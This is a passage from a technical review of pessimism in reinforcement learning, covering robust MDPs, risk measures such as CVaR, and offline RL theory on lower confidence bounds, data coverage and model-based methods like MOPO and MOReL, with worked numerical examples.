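The method fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain too, because a policy's visit counts then differ between theories. Xu and Mannor give a small example in which the best compromise depends on how the agent reached its current state. The agent starts by going left or right with equal probability. The right branch always leads to a junction. The left branch leads to a reward of 10 under the nominal model, but to the same junction in the worst case. At the junction, the agent can take a safe reward of 5 or a gamble that yields 8 under the nominal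 model and 4 in the worst case.

Suppose the agent gives the nominal and worst-case values equal weight. If it reaches the junction from the left, the nominal model must be false, since it gives that event zero probability. Only the worst case matters, so the agent should take the 5. If it arrives from the right, both models are still possible. The gamble averages 6, so the agent should take it. This policy has a nominal value of 9 and a worst-case value of 4.5. An agent that forgets where it came from and always gambles also has a nominal value of 9, but its worst-case value is 4.

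The adversary in this example chooses separately in each state, so a fully pessimistic agent would need no memory. An agent seeking the best compromise does need memory, because it adds expectations under two theories and its route is evidence about which one is true. Xu and Mannor conclude that finding the best compromise may be intractable in general.

### How costly pessimism was in small experiments

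Gaskett's 2003 cliff world, where an agent that learned from worst outcomes jumped off the cliff at once, is an early case of caution costing far more than it saved. Gaskett also tested a compromise. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After each step it moves this estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Gaskett's version moves it toward

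r + γ[(1 − b) · max Q(s′, a′) + b · min Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum and minimum run over the next actions a′. With b = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with b = 1 the agent expects to follow every action with its own worst choice. García and Fernández report that an agent with b = 0.5 was about as pessimistic as one using Heger's algorithm, although it did sometimes reach the goal.

Setting b = 0.5 helped so little because the worst next action beside a cliff is to step off, and the agent values each step as if it had an even chance of doing so at the next one. It therefore rates its chance of surviving ten steps at about 1 in 1,000. This kind of pessimism concerns bad luck and the agent's own mistakes rather than doubt about theories, but caution applied at every step compounds in both cases. Heger's other remedy was to ignore very bad returns if their probability is below a chosen limit.

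Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, measured how much expected reward agents give up when they plan for the worst case over rival transition probabilities. One test problem is maintaining a machine that has eight stages of wear and two kinds of repair. The machine earns a reward of 20 per step until it breaks down, and less during repairs. The other is treating a patient who has five states of health, plus death, with a low, medium or high dose. Lower doses earn more reward because they are less invasive, but the patient may die sooner.

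In both problems, each transition probability in a plausible theory could differ from its nominal value by up to a fixed amount, and the total error in each state was also limited. The sets of plausible theories were s-rectangular. The table compares the nominal policy, which is best under the nominal model, with the maximin policy. Scores are scaled so that the nominal policy gets 100 under the nominal model.

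| Problem | Largest error in a probability | Nominal policy, worst case | Maximin policy, nominal model | Maximin policy, worst case | Nominal score given up | Worst-case score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.05 | 91.74 | 99.28 | 91.90 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Machine | 0.07 | 88.56 | 98.53 | 89.09 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Machine | 0.09 | 85.46 | 97.81 | 86.62 | 2.19 | 1.16 |
| Patient | 0.05 | 45.75 | 91.48 | 52.09 | 8.52 | 6.34 |
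| Patient | 0.07 | 37.37 | 91.35 | 44.39 | 8.65 | 7.02 |
| Patient | 0.09 | 31.51 | 89.56 | 38.69 | 10.44 | 7.18 |

In all six rows, the maximin policy gave up more expected reward than it gained in worst-case reward, so an agent that weighted the two equally would have kept the nominal policy. Pessimism did little good or harm in the machine problem. It made a real difference in the patient problem, where the nominal policy could lose over two thirds of its value, but even the best policy could recover only a small part of that loss.

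The worst case may never happen, so Goyal and Grand-Clement also drew 10,000 models at random, letting every probability vary by up to the fixed amount. With errors of up to 0.09 in the machine problem, the maximin policy did slightly worse than the nominal policy, averaging 95.8 compared with 97.6.

Goyal and Grand-Clement recommended factor-based sets as a less cautious alternative. For the machine, the maximin policy for such a set was always the same as the nominal policy. For the patient, with errors of up to 0.09, the maximin policy gave up 7.08 of the nominal score to gain 0.93 in the worst case. Grand-Clément and colleagues later proved that when rewards don't depend on the next state, as in these problems, a factor-based set has the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set containing it. The milder results must therefore come from the size and shape of the sets that Goyal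 and Grand-Clement chose.

### Softer forms of caution

#### Percentiles

Delage and Mannor proposed in 2010 that an agent should ignore a small share of the theories. The agent looks for the policy with the highest floor y such that

P(V(π, ν) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability is the agent's own, over theories, and ε is the chance of failure that its designer will tolerate. With ε = 0.2 in the three-theory example, the floors are 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.5 for C, so the agent takes B and recovers the 0.13 that full pessimism gives up on average.

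This resembles leaving the least probable theories out of the plausible set, but it is less cautious because the agent leaves out whichever theories are worst for each policy, and these can differ between policies. The floor for a policy is therefore at least as high as its worst case over any set of theories with a posterior probability of at least 1 − ε.

A set can support the guarantee even when it probably doesn't contain the true theory. In the example, a set containing only Theory 2 gives exactly the right floor for all three actions, although Theory 2 has a probability of 0.3. This works because, for each action, the true theory has an 80% chance of being at least as good as Theory 2. *Robust Exploration with Tight Bayesian Plausibility Sets* applies the same idea to optimistic bounds, tightening them by fitting the shape of the set to the value function.

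The weakness of a percentile is that it doesn't depend on how bad the excluded theories are. The agent would still choose B even if B were worth −1,000 under Theory 3. García and Fernández add that such thresholds are hard to choose and easily end up too permissive or too restrictive.

#### The average of the worst theories

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, accounts for the size of the disaster. An agent that applies it to theories scores each policy by its average value over a chosen share of the posterior where the policy does worst, such as the worst half. In the example, the worst half for B consists of Theory 3, with probability 0.2, and Theory 2, with probability 0.3. B's score is (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.5 = 0.46, so the agent prefers C. It switches to B once it averages over more than about the worst 57%. With a share of 100% the agent maximizes its posterior average, and with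 a small enough share it is fully pessimistic.

CVaR is also a worst case, but with a weaker adversary. For CVaR over the worst half, the adversary can at most double each theory's probability. In the three-theory example, it can therefore raise Theory 3's probability to at most 0.4, leaving 0.6 on the other two.

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses one risk measure for randomness within a model and another for uncertainty about which model is correct. In its example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the true income distribution. The policymaker can calculate that average under each possible distribution, then average the results over the worst half of the distributions. Merging the two kinds of uncertainty gives a different objective, which no longer separates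 the caution applied to each.

Their agent reapplies both measures at every step, which makes planning tractable but can bring back some of the excess caution. Take the delivery robot from earlier, whose trip is worth 9 because exactly one of its two legs is into the wind, and suppose both wind directions are equally likely. If the robot averages over the worst half of theories once, for the whole trip, it correctly values the trip at 9. If it does this separately for each leg, it expects a headwind on both and values the trip at 8.

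#### Charging the adversary

A planner can also let the adversary choose any theory at all but charge it for straying from the nominal model. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the charge, the minimum has a simple form:

min over p of [Σ p(s′)V(s′) + KL(p, p̂)/θ] = −(1/θ) · ln Σ p̂(s′) · exp(−θV(s′))

A higher θ reduces the adversary's penalty for departing from the nominal probabilities, which makes the agent more cautious. The adversary's best choice is to multiply each nominal probability by exp(−θV(s′)) and rescale, which shifts probability smoothly toward bad outcomes. In the earlier example, the action's successors are worth 10, 5 and 0, with nominal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With θ = 0.1, the adversary changes these probabilities to about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. The average falls from 7.5 to 6.20, but the penalty adds 0.68, so the agent scores the action at 6.88.

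The right-hand side no longer contains an adversary and is the exponential utility in the equivalence that García and Fernández report. When θ is small, the score is roughly the average minus θ/2 times the variance. An agent built this way gives up reward even when it has nothing left to learn. For example, if θ = 1, it scores the earlier bet on a fair coin, which pays 1 or 0, at 0.38, below its average of 0.5.

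An agent can avoid this by applying the charge to its posterior over theories instead of to the next state. Its score for a policy is then

−(1/θ) · ln Σ w(ν) · exp(−θV(π, ν))

The coin bet keeps its full value of 0.5 because its value is the same under every theory. In the three-theory example, this agent takes B when θ is below about 2.8 and C when it is above. As the agent learns from data which theory is true, the score approaches the policy's ordinary expected value and the expected reward lost to caution shrinks to zero.

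#### Breaking ties

All these criteria give up some worst-case reward to get more under other theories. When several policies share the highest worst case, the agent can do better under other theories without lowering its worst case. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) call a policy best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every theory in the set and better under at least one. They prove that, when the adversary chooses separately in each state, at least one maximin policy is best-effort.

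In one example with two states, the agent earns 1 per step in the second state. From the first state, the first action leads to the second state with probability ξ and the second action does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If ξ is 0, the agent never leaves the first state, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero and a standard worst-case planner may return any of them. But the second action is better for every other value of ξ. With ξ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first.

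To find a best-effort policy, the algorithm collects the maximin policies and keeps those with the highest best-case value. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values change as the probabilities move away from the worst case or the best case. Abate and colleagues tested this on grids where the agent sometimes slips. For each direction, the agent had two actions with the same worst-case chance of slipping, but one of them might slip less often.

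PRISM, a widely used program for analyzing MDPs, did not account for this difference. When its input listed the potentially better action second, the program chose that action in only 21% to 23% of states, compared with 100% when tie-breaking was added. Checking the best case less than doubled the running time, and in a separate test, comparing slopes added less than 10%.

Tie-breaking doesn't help the agent in the three-theory example, because C alone has the highest worst case. It should help most when the plausible set contains a theory under which every policy fails, since a purely pessimistic agent is then indifferent among all its options, including terrible ones. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies whose worst case is close to the highest, which would again mean giving up a little worst-case reward for the improvement.

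### Does robustness take more data?

A robust agent may give up expected reward, and it may also need more experience to find a good policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. Robustness can raise or lower this number, depending on the shape of the set of plausible models.

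A total variation ball can make learning easier. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that γ = 0.99. In an ordinary MDP, the best and worst states can differ in value by as much as 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If the adversary can move 0.1 of probability to the worst state at every step, no advantage lasts long, and the gap is at most

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 9.2

In the standard bound, the number of samples needed to estimate an average to a fixed accuracy grows with the square of the range. The narrower range therefore cuts that number by a factor of more than 100.

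A Kullback–Leibler ball can do the opposite, because it lets the adversary make rare events much more likely. Suppose that an action causes a disaster once in 1,000 tries. Within a ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can raise that probability to almost 4%. But after 1,000 tries, there is still a 37% chance that the agent has never seen the disaster. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the adversary cannot raise it. This error shifts the nominal estimate by 0.001 times the damage, and the robust estimate by nearly 40 times as much.

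More data also reduce the expected reward lost to pessimism if the set of plausible models reflects only statistical error, though not for actions that the agent avoids. If the designer fixes the set's radius to protect against later changes in the world, the loss persists however much data the agent collects.

Recent tests of learning agents mainly measure the benefits of robustness. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 robust methods with standard ones across 273 kinds of disturbance, including altered physics, false sensor readings and delayed actions. The robust methods did better on average, although both groups did much worse as the disturbances grew. Methods that learn by interacting with the world gained more from robustness than methods that learn from fixed data.

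These averages don't measure how much reward worst-case planning gives up. Only some of the 17 methods plan against a set of theories, while others tamper with the agent's observations during training or vary the physics of a simulator. An average over disturbed conditions also leaves out any reward a robust method loses when nothing has changed. Han and colleagues say that robustness outside the training environment often conflicts with doing as well as possible inside it. A designer also can't count on a method to protect against the disturbance it was meant for, because that disturbance did not reliably predict where the method did well.

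## When does pessimism earn more than trusting the most likely theory?

Pessimism is most likely to earn extra reward when an agent can't collect more data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent receives a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states, and must choose a policy without trying any actions itself. Optimism loses its main advantage here because the agent can't try uncertain actions and learn from the results. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* gives health records and recorded human driving as examples, since experiments in those settings could be costly or dangerous. The policy that produced the record, called the behavior policy, may have taken some actions thousands of times and others hardly ever.

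### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who estimates the value of every policy from the record and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to do worse than estimated. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because choosing the highest favors estimates with positive errors.

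The curse doesn't reduce reward in this case, since the three options are equally good. It does when a chance error makes a worse option look best, which happens easily when some estimates are much less reliable than others. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* calls this problem spurious correlation. The agent chooses a policy using the same data that produced the errors in its estimates, so it tends to pick policies whose value the data happen to overestimate. Pessimism can remove this source of regret, but no method can make up for a lack of data about the best policy.

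The simplest example is a bandit, a problem with only one state, whose actions are called arms. Suppose each try of an arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. One arm averages 0.8, and the dataset contains 10,000 tries of it. A hundred other arms each average 0.5, and the dataset contains one try of each.

About 50 of these hundred arms won on their only try, so their recorded average is 1. The chance that none of the hundred won is less than 1 in 10³⁰. The theory that best fits the data is that the winners always win, and an agent that trusts it picks one of them and earns 0.5 on average instead of the good arm's 0.8. Another million tries of the good arm would not change this.

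A pessimistic agent compares lower confidence bounds instead. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, subtract a penalty from each arm's average:

√(ln(2A/δ) / 2n)

where A is the number of arms, n is how often the record contains this arm, and δ is the tolerated chance that any of the bounds is wrong. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.02 for the good arm, which leaves a lower bound of 0.78. For an arm with one try the penalty is more than 2, so the lower bound is simply 0, the least an arm can pay. The pessimistic agent takes the good arm.

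If the payoffs are reversed, the arm with 10,000 tries pays 0.5 and the other hundred pay 0.8. The agent that trusts the best-fitting theory again takes an arm that won its only try, but now earns 0.8. The pessimistic agent takes the familiar arm, whose lower bound is 0.48, and earns 0.5. Each agent earns 0.3 less than the other in one of the two cases.

The pessimist loses in the reversed case partly because it judges every arm separately, as with a rectangular set. About 80 of the hundred single tries won, which is good evidence about the hundred arms as a group. Choosing one of these arms at random is also a policy, and all 100 tries are evidence about its value. The same formula gives it a lower bound of about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is above 0.48. A pessimistic agent that considered this random policy and bounded its value directly would earn 0.8 in the reversed case. It would still take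 the good arm in the original case, where the random policy's lower bound is only about 0.3.

#### Averaging can also lift the curse

Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian remedy rather than worst-case choice. It starts from a prior, which pulls unreliable estimates toward what one would expect without the data. If the agent initially considers every payoff rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, a single win raises its estimate for an arm to only 2/3. That is below 0.8 and above 0.5, so the agent chooses correctly in both versions of the example.

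However, the result depends on the prior. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.9 from each arm and gives this expectation as much weight as ten tries. After a single win its estimate is 10/11 (about 0.91), and in the original case it takes a bad arm. Confidence bounds need no prior, which is an advantage when nobody has a trustworthy one. With a correct prior, averaging should do better. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) tested this on artificial bandit problems drawn from the agent's prior, and the agent that maximized its Bayesian estimate earned more on average than one that first subtracted an uncertainty penalty.

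### One overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) argue in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that ordinary problems are much like the example of a hundred arms with one try each, because every policy is in effect an arm. With four actions in each of 64 states, an agent has about 3 × 10³⁸ deterministic policies. Most of them are bad, and no record could contain enough data to evaluate them all, so some bad policy will probably look excellent.

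Their central result shows how errors in the estimates turn into regret. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy and V̂(π) its estimated value. Let π\* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest estimate. For any other policy π, the agent's regret splits into four parts:

V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The third part cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher estimate than π̂. The fourth is the overestimate of the chosen policy, which is at most the largest overestimate of any policy. All this is true whichever π we compare with, so we can use the one that gives the lowest total:

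regret ≤ min over π of {[V(π\*) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)]} + max over π of [V̂(π) − V(π)]

The minimum is small if there is at least one nearly optimal policy that the agent does not underestimate by much, even if it badly underestimates many other good policies. The maximum is small only if the agent overestimates no policy by much, so a single large overestimate can lead it to choose a bad policy.

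The table applies the bound to the bandit. The pessimistic agent's estimates are its lower confidence bounds.

| Familiar arm / other arms | Agent chooses by | Minimum term | Maximum term | Bound | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.5 | Highest average | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 / 0.5 | Highest lower bound | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.8 | Highest average | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
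| 0.5 / 0.8 | Highest lower bound | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent fails in the first row because it overestimates a bad arm by 0.5. In the last row, it fails because it underestimates every good arm by 0.8, so the familiar arm looks best even though it is 0.3 worse than the best arm.

#### How much to subtract

Suppose that, with high probability, the estimate for each policy is wrong by at most u(π). An agent that subtracts λu(π) from its estimates can then underestimate a policy by at most (1 + λ)u(π) and overestimate it by at most (1 − λ)u(π). The bound becomes

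regret ≤ min over π of {[V(π\*) − V(π)] + (1 + λ)u(π)} + (1 − λ) · max over π of u(π)

The guarantee at λ = 0 is good only if the agent is nearly certain about every policy, but at λ = 1 the last term disappears, and knowing the value of one good policy well is enough. In the original bandit, where u is 0.02 for the familiar arm and 1 for the others, the bound falls from 1.02 at λ = 0 to 0.53 at λ = 0.5 and 0.04 at λ = 1.

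Buckman and colleagues say that the best λ generally lies between 0 and 1, although raising λ never worsens their bound, because no single policy's uncertainty exceeds the maximum. A moderate λ can still earn more than a larger one because the bound allows for the largest possible errors, and actual errors are usually smaller. With λ = 0.3, an arm that won its only try scores 0.7, while the familiar arm scores about 0.79 in the original case and 0.49 in the reversed case, so the agent chooses correctly in both. Buckman and colleagues point out that a designer can't find such a λ by testing the resulting policies in the world, because offline learning rules out such tests.

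The penalty also has to differ between policies. If the agent subtracts the same constant from every estimate, the changes in the maximum and minimum terms cancel, and the choice stays the same. Pessimism therefore makes no difference in a bandit whose arms have all been tried the same number of times.

### Penalties for uncertainty and for leaving the data

Buckman and colleagues compare two ways to be pessimistic in problems with many steps. An uncertainty-aware agent subtracts a penalty at every step, which is larger when it has less data about the action. They note that this is equivalent to solving a robust MDP built from the data, which is the worst-case planning described earlier. A proximal agent subtracts a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from those in the record. It needs only an estimate of the behavior policy, which made it popular with neural networks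 because in 2020 nobody had a sound way to calculate the networks' uncertainty.

Buckman and colleagues derive the proximal penalty from the uncertainty penalty by assuming that the agent is maximally uncertain about every action, however much data it has. A proximal agent may therefore keep avoiding an action after the data have shown beyond doubt that it is better, and even unlimited data do not guarantee that the agent finds the best policy. An uncertainty-aware agent's penalties, by contrast, shrink as the data grow.

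They tested both kinds of agent in a standard toy environment, a gridworld with 64 squares and four directions of movement. Each move went in a random direction with probability 0.2. In the first test, the record contained 2,000 transitions, and the behavior policy ranged from completely random to optimal. In the second, the behavior policy acted randomly half the time, and the record grew from 1 transition to 200,000.

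Averaged over 1,000 trials, the results matched the theory. An agent that imitated the record did well only when the behavior policy did. An agent that trusted its estimates did well on random data, which covered most actions, and badly on data from a nearly deterministic policy. The uncertainty-aware agent did best overall and approached the optimum as the record grew. The proximal agent did somewhat better than imitation but stopped short of the optimum.

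The other experiments used neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Each dataset contained 500,000 transitions collected by a behavior policy, which ranged from nearly optimal to random. Buckman and colleagues could test only proximal pessimism here. The proximal agent imitated good behavior policies and improved on them somewhat when the data were more varied. The agent that used its estimates without pessimism did badly on data from a nearly optimal policy.

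Freeway was the exception: the pessimistic agent barely improved on imitation, although the agent that trusted its estimates was nearly optimal when the behavior policy mixed good and random moves. A permanent penalty for leaving the behavior policy could well explain this, because the Freeway data were evidently good enough to support leaving it. The evidence is thin, though, because each setting had three runs and scores swung widely during training. For worlds with a limited number of states, such as the gridworld, theorists have since confirmed much more precisely that uncertainty penalties use data well.

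### The data need to cover only a good policy

Before 2020, most guarantees for offline learning required the data to cover every policy the agent might consider. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* removed this requirement. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backward. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty Γ that is large enough to cover the likely error of this estimate. It keeps the result within the range of possible values, picks the best action in each state, and moves to the step before. With high probability,

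regret ≤ 2 · E[Γ(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ(s_H, a_H)]

where H is the number of steps and the average is over the states and actions that the best policy would go through. Gaps in the data elsewhere do not matter.

The proof is short for a bandit. Let b(a) be the penalty for arm a, a\* the best arm and â the arm with the highest lower bound. The true value of â is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of a\*. The lower bound of a\* is at most 2b(a\*) below its true value, because its average may be too low by up to b(a\*) and the agent then subtracts another b(a\*). So the regret is at most 2b(a\*), and no other arm's penalty appears in the bound. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) draws the general lesson that an agent that maximizes lower bounds loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best policy.

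The theorem assumes that the data come from the world in which the agent will act, but it requires no minimum amount of data. If the data lack the actions that the best policy would take, though, Γ is large for those actions and the bound may exceed the largest possible regret, which would make it uninformative.

Rashidinejad and colleagues express coverage as a single number:

C\* = max over s and a of d\*(s, a) / μ(s, a)

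Here d\*(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the best policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is that pair's share of the data. If the best policy produced the data, C\* is 1. In a bandit, C\* is 1 divided by the best arm's share of the data, so C\* is 1.01 in the original example and 10,100 in the reversed one.

For N tries in total, their method has a regret of at most

2 · √(C\* · ln(2A/δ) / N)

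with probability at least 1 − 2δ. In the original example, with δ = 0.05, this is about 0.06. In the reversed example the formula gives more than 1, so it guarantees nothing. The agent doesn't need to know C\* to benefit from good coverage. The same bound also applies to any other arm, with that arm's coverage in place of the best arm's, so the agent does nearly as well as the best option that the data cover well.

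#### Compared with imitation

In the original example, an agent could also have succeeded by copying the most common action in the record. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when more than half of the pulls in a bandit's record are of the best arm, the error of this rule shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. Lower confidence bounds can't match that rate without losing their guarantee for less favorable data.

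But copying fails when the record mixes good and bad behavior. If the record also contained 20,000 tries of an arm with a reward of 0.3, an imitator would choose that arm, while the pessimistic agent would still choose the one with a reward of 0.8. When there are at least two states and each requires a separate decision, choosing by lower confidence bounds is nearly optimal at every level of coverage. Its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/N when almost all the data come from an expert, and to 1/√N when the data are more mixed.

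#### What later theory added

For MDPs with S states, the 2021 analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues needed a number of samples that grew as

S · C\* / [(1 − γ)⁵ε²]

to bring the regret below ε. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 monograph, present a sharper result from 2024 in which the exponent 5 becomes 3. With γ = 0.99, that reduces the requirement by a factor of 10,000. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can need fewer samples in general. The improvement comes from a more precise penalty and from reusing the whole record in every round of calculation, where earlier proofs had assumed fresh data each time. The required number can be much smaller than the number of transition probabilities in the model, so a pessimistic agent can find a good policy with too little data to learn how its whole world works.

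Chen and colleagues also give a simple example in which an agent picks the arm with the highest average reward in its data. The true average reward is 1 for one arm and 0 for the other, individual rewards are noisy, and the data include only one try of the worse arm. The agent picks the worse arm at least 7.5% of the time, no matter how many times the better arm was tried.

Similar results exist for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information, such as a patient's age, before making a single choice. According to *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), methods that maximize estimated value need the behavior policy to have taken every relevant action often enough in every situation. Work from 2025 showed that a pessimistic method needs this only for the actions the best policy would take, if the behavior policy's probabilities are known.

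### Optimism can be minimax optimal too

These theorems seem to settle the matter in favor of pessimism. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, showed that the conclusion depends on which problems the theorist allows. They consider rules that score each arm of a bandit by

average + c / √n

where n is the number of tries. A negative c makes the agent pessimistic, a positive c makes it optimistic, and with c = 0 it trusts the averages. A rule is minimax optimal if its regret on the problem that suits it worst is about as low as any rule can achieve. Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, every c within the usual confidence range passes this test. The worst-case regret is always about 1/√n for the arm with the fewest tries.

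This is because they fix the number of tries and allow any arm to be the best. A pessimistic agent then does worst when the best arm has hardly any tries, as in the reversed bandit, while an agent that trusts its averages does worst when a bad arm has hardly any tries and those few happen to go well. Neither worst case is much better than the other. Rashidinejad and colleagues compare rules only on problems where C\* is below some limit, which excludes the pessimist's worst case. The two results are consistent, but a designer who relies on the second result assumes that the record contains plenty of good behavior.

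Comparing the rules problem by problem doesn't identify a best one either. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule has far higher regret than some rival on at least one problem, even when the comparison includes only minimax-optimal rules.

#### Further reasons to prefer pessimism

One reason is that the conditions for pessimism to succeed are easier to meet. Xiao and colleagues show that a pessimistic agent does well if at least one good arm has been tried many times. An optimistic agent needs every arm that is worse than some good arm to have been tried many times, so that none of them still looks promising. If a random half of ten arms have been tried many times and the rest once each, pessimism has the better regret bound with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two arms, one of which has been tried many times, the probability is only 50%. Simulations of actual regret showed the same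 trend, with pessimism doing better on nearly all problems once there were many arms. Real data may favor pessimism more than random data does, since people usually collect data while trying to do something well.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a new criterion, which divides the regret by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when you already know which arm is best. Pessimism is nearly optimal by this measure, while optimism and trusting the averages can do arbitrarily badly. However, the criterion allows a large regret whenever the best arm has been tried only a few times, which is exactly when pessimism fails. It therefore describes what pessimism is good at more than it gives an independent reason to prefer it, and Xiao and colleagues call it only a characterization.

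A more practical standard is the behavior policy, which produced the data. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) points out that pessimism has an additional advantage in this comparison. In the original bandit, the behavior policy averaged about 0.797, while the pessimistic agent earns 0.8 and the agent that trusts its averages earns 0.5. In the reversed case, the behavior policy averaged about 0.503, and the pessimistic agent earns only 0.003 less. For a hospital that already has a reasonable treatment policy, avoiding a much worse one may matter more than finding a better one.

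The same work covers agents that start with a fixed dataset and then act and learn for a limited time. Pessimism tends to suit short periods, when the agent has little time to benefit from what it discovers, and optimism tends to suit long ones. The length at which optimism becomes better depends on the problem. Neither was best over all lengths on both measures, regret and performance relative to the behavior policy. An algorithm that balanced pessimism and optimism stayed competitive with both.

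### When the objective already keeps the agent close to the data

Some of the newest theory concerns agents whose objective itself discourages unfamiliar behavior. Such an agent maximizes

expected reward − (1/η) · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is a reference policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the two policies' action probabilities. A small η keeps the agent close to π₀. In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for this objective makes no action more than e^η times as likely as π₀ does. If π₀ also produced the data, then the data automatically cover the best policy to some extent.

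This makes pessimism less important when η is small. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that a pessimistic method's regret on this objective shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, instead of the usual 1/√n. The bound grows with η and with how poorly the data cover the best policy. A method without pessimism also achieves 1/n, but its bound has an extra factor of e^η. That factor is less than 3 when η = 1 but about 22,000 when η = 10, which makes the case for pessimism strong again. For problems with many steps and random transitions, *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is needed when the pull toward the reference policy is strong.

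## How is pessimism built into neural networks, and does it help?

Most of the penalties in these theorems depend on how often the agent has tried an action, because that count indicates how wrong its estimate might be. Counts are of little use with neural networks, since a robot's positions and speeds hardly ever repeat exactly. A network predicts an outcome for any state and action, however far they lie from its training data, but it doesn't identify the other models that fit the data equally well. Training a policy on these predictions still favors actions whose outcomes the network overestimates, so designers have had to find substitutes for the plausible set.

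### Subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward

The most common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks that have the same design and learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Each network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution over the next state and reward. The networks usually agree near the data and disagree elsewhere. An ensemble can therefore serve as a small set of plausible models, and the disagreement between its members as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

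Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the predicted reward r̂ wherever the learned model may be wrong:

r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error, such as the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. The agent then trains in the learned model with these reduced rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error of u can shift the estimated value of the next state by at most u/(1 − γ). Setting λ to γ/(1 − γ) therefore makes the penalized value of every policy a lower bound on its true value. The implied set of plausible models is rectangular, with a ball of radius u(s, a) around each prediction.

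Yu and colleagues prove that the true value of the resulting policy is at least

max over π of [V(π) − 2λ · ε(π)]

where V(π) is the true value of π and ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along the route that π takes in the learned model. As with pessimistic value iteration, the model needs to be accurate only where some good policy goes. The penalty is severe, though. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 costs 0.99, nearly the most that any step can pay. In practice, the designer chooses λ by hand.

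Nobody can calculate u for a neural network either. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which is different from how much the networks disagree. Suppose five networks predict that a robot will end up at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 meters, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their predictions differ widely, but u is only 0.1. If all five correctly predict a noisy outcome with a standard deviation of 2, u is 2, even though the agent has nothing left to learn. Yu and colleagues wanted u to capture both ignorance and chance, and acknowledge that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

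Measuring real disagreement helps only if the networks disagree where they are wrong. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that getting a network's confidence to match its accuracy is notoriously hard. In offline reinforcement learning, confidence must also match accuracy on states outside the data, because the new policy will probably visit them.

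### Ending the story at the edge of the data

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown instead of applying a gradual penalty. A detector classifies a pair as known if it can guarantee that the network's total variation error there is at most ε, and as unknown otherwise. In the modified world-model, known pairs behave as the network predicts, while unknown pairs send the agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step gives the lowest possible reward. This approximates the worst case over all models that roughly agree with the network on known pairs and may behave in any way elsewhere.

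Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that γ = 0.99, so values range from −100 to 100. Apart from errors in planning and in the starting state, the regret is at most

39,600 · ε + 200 · E[γᵀ]

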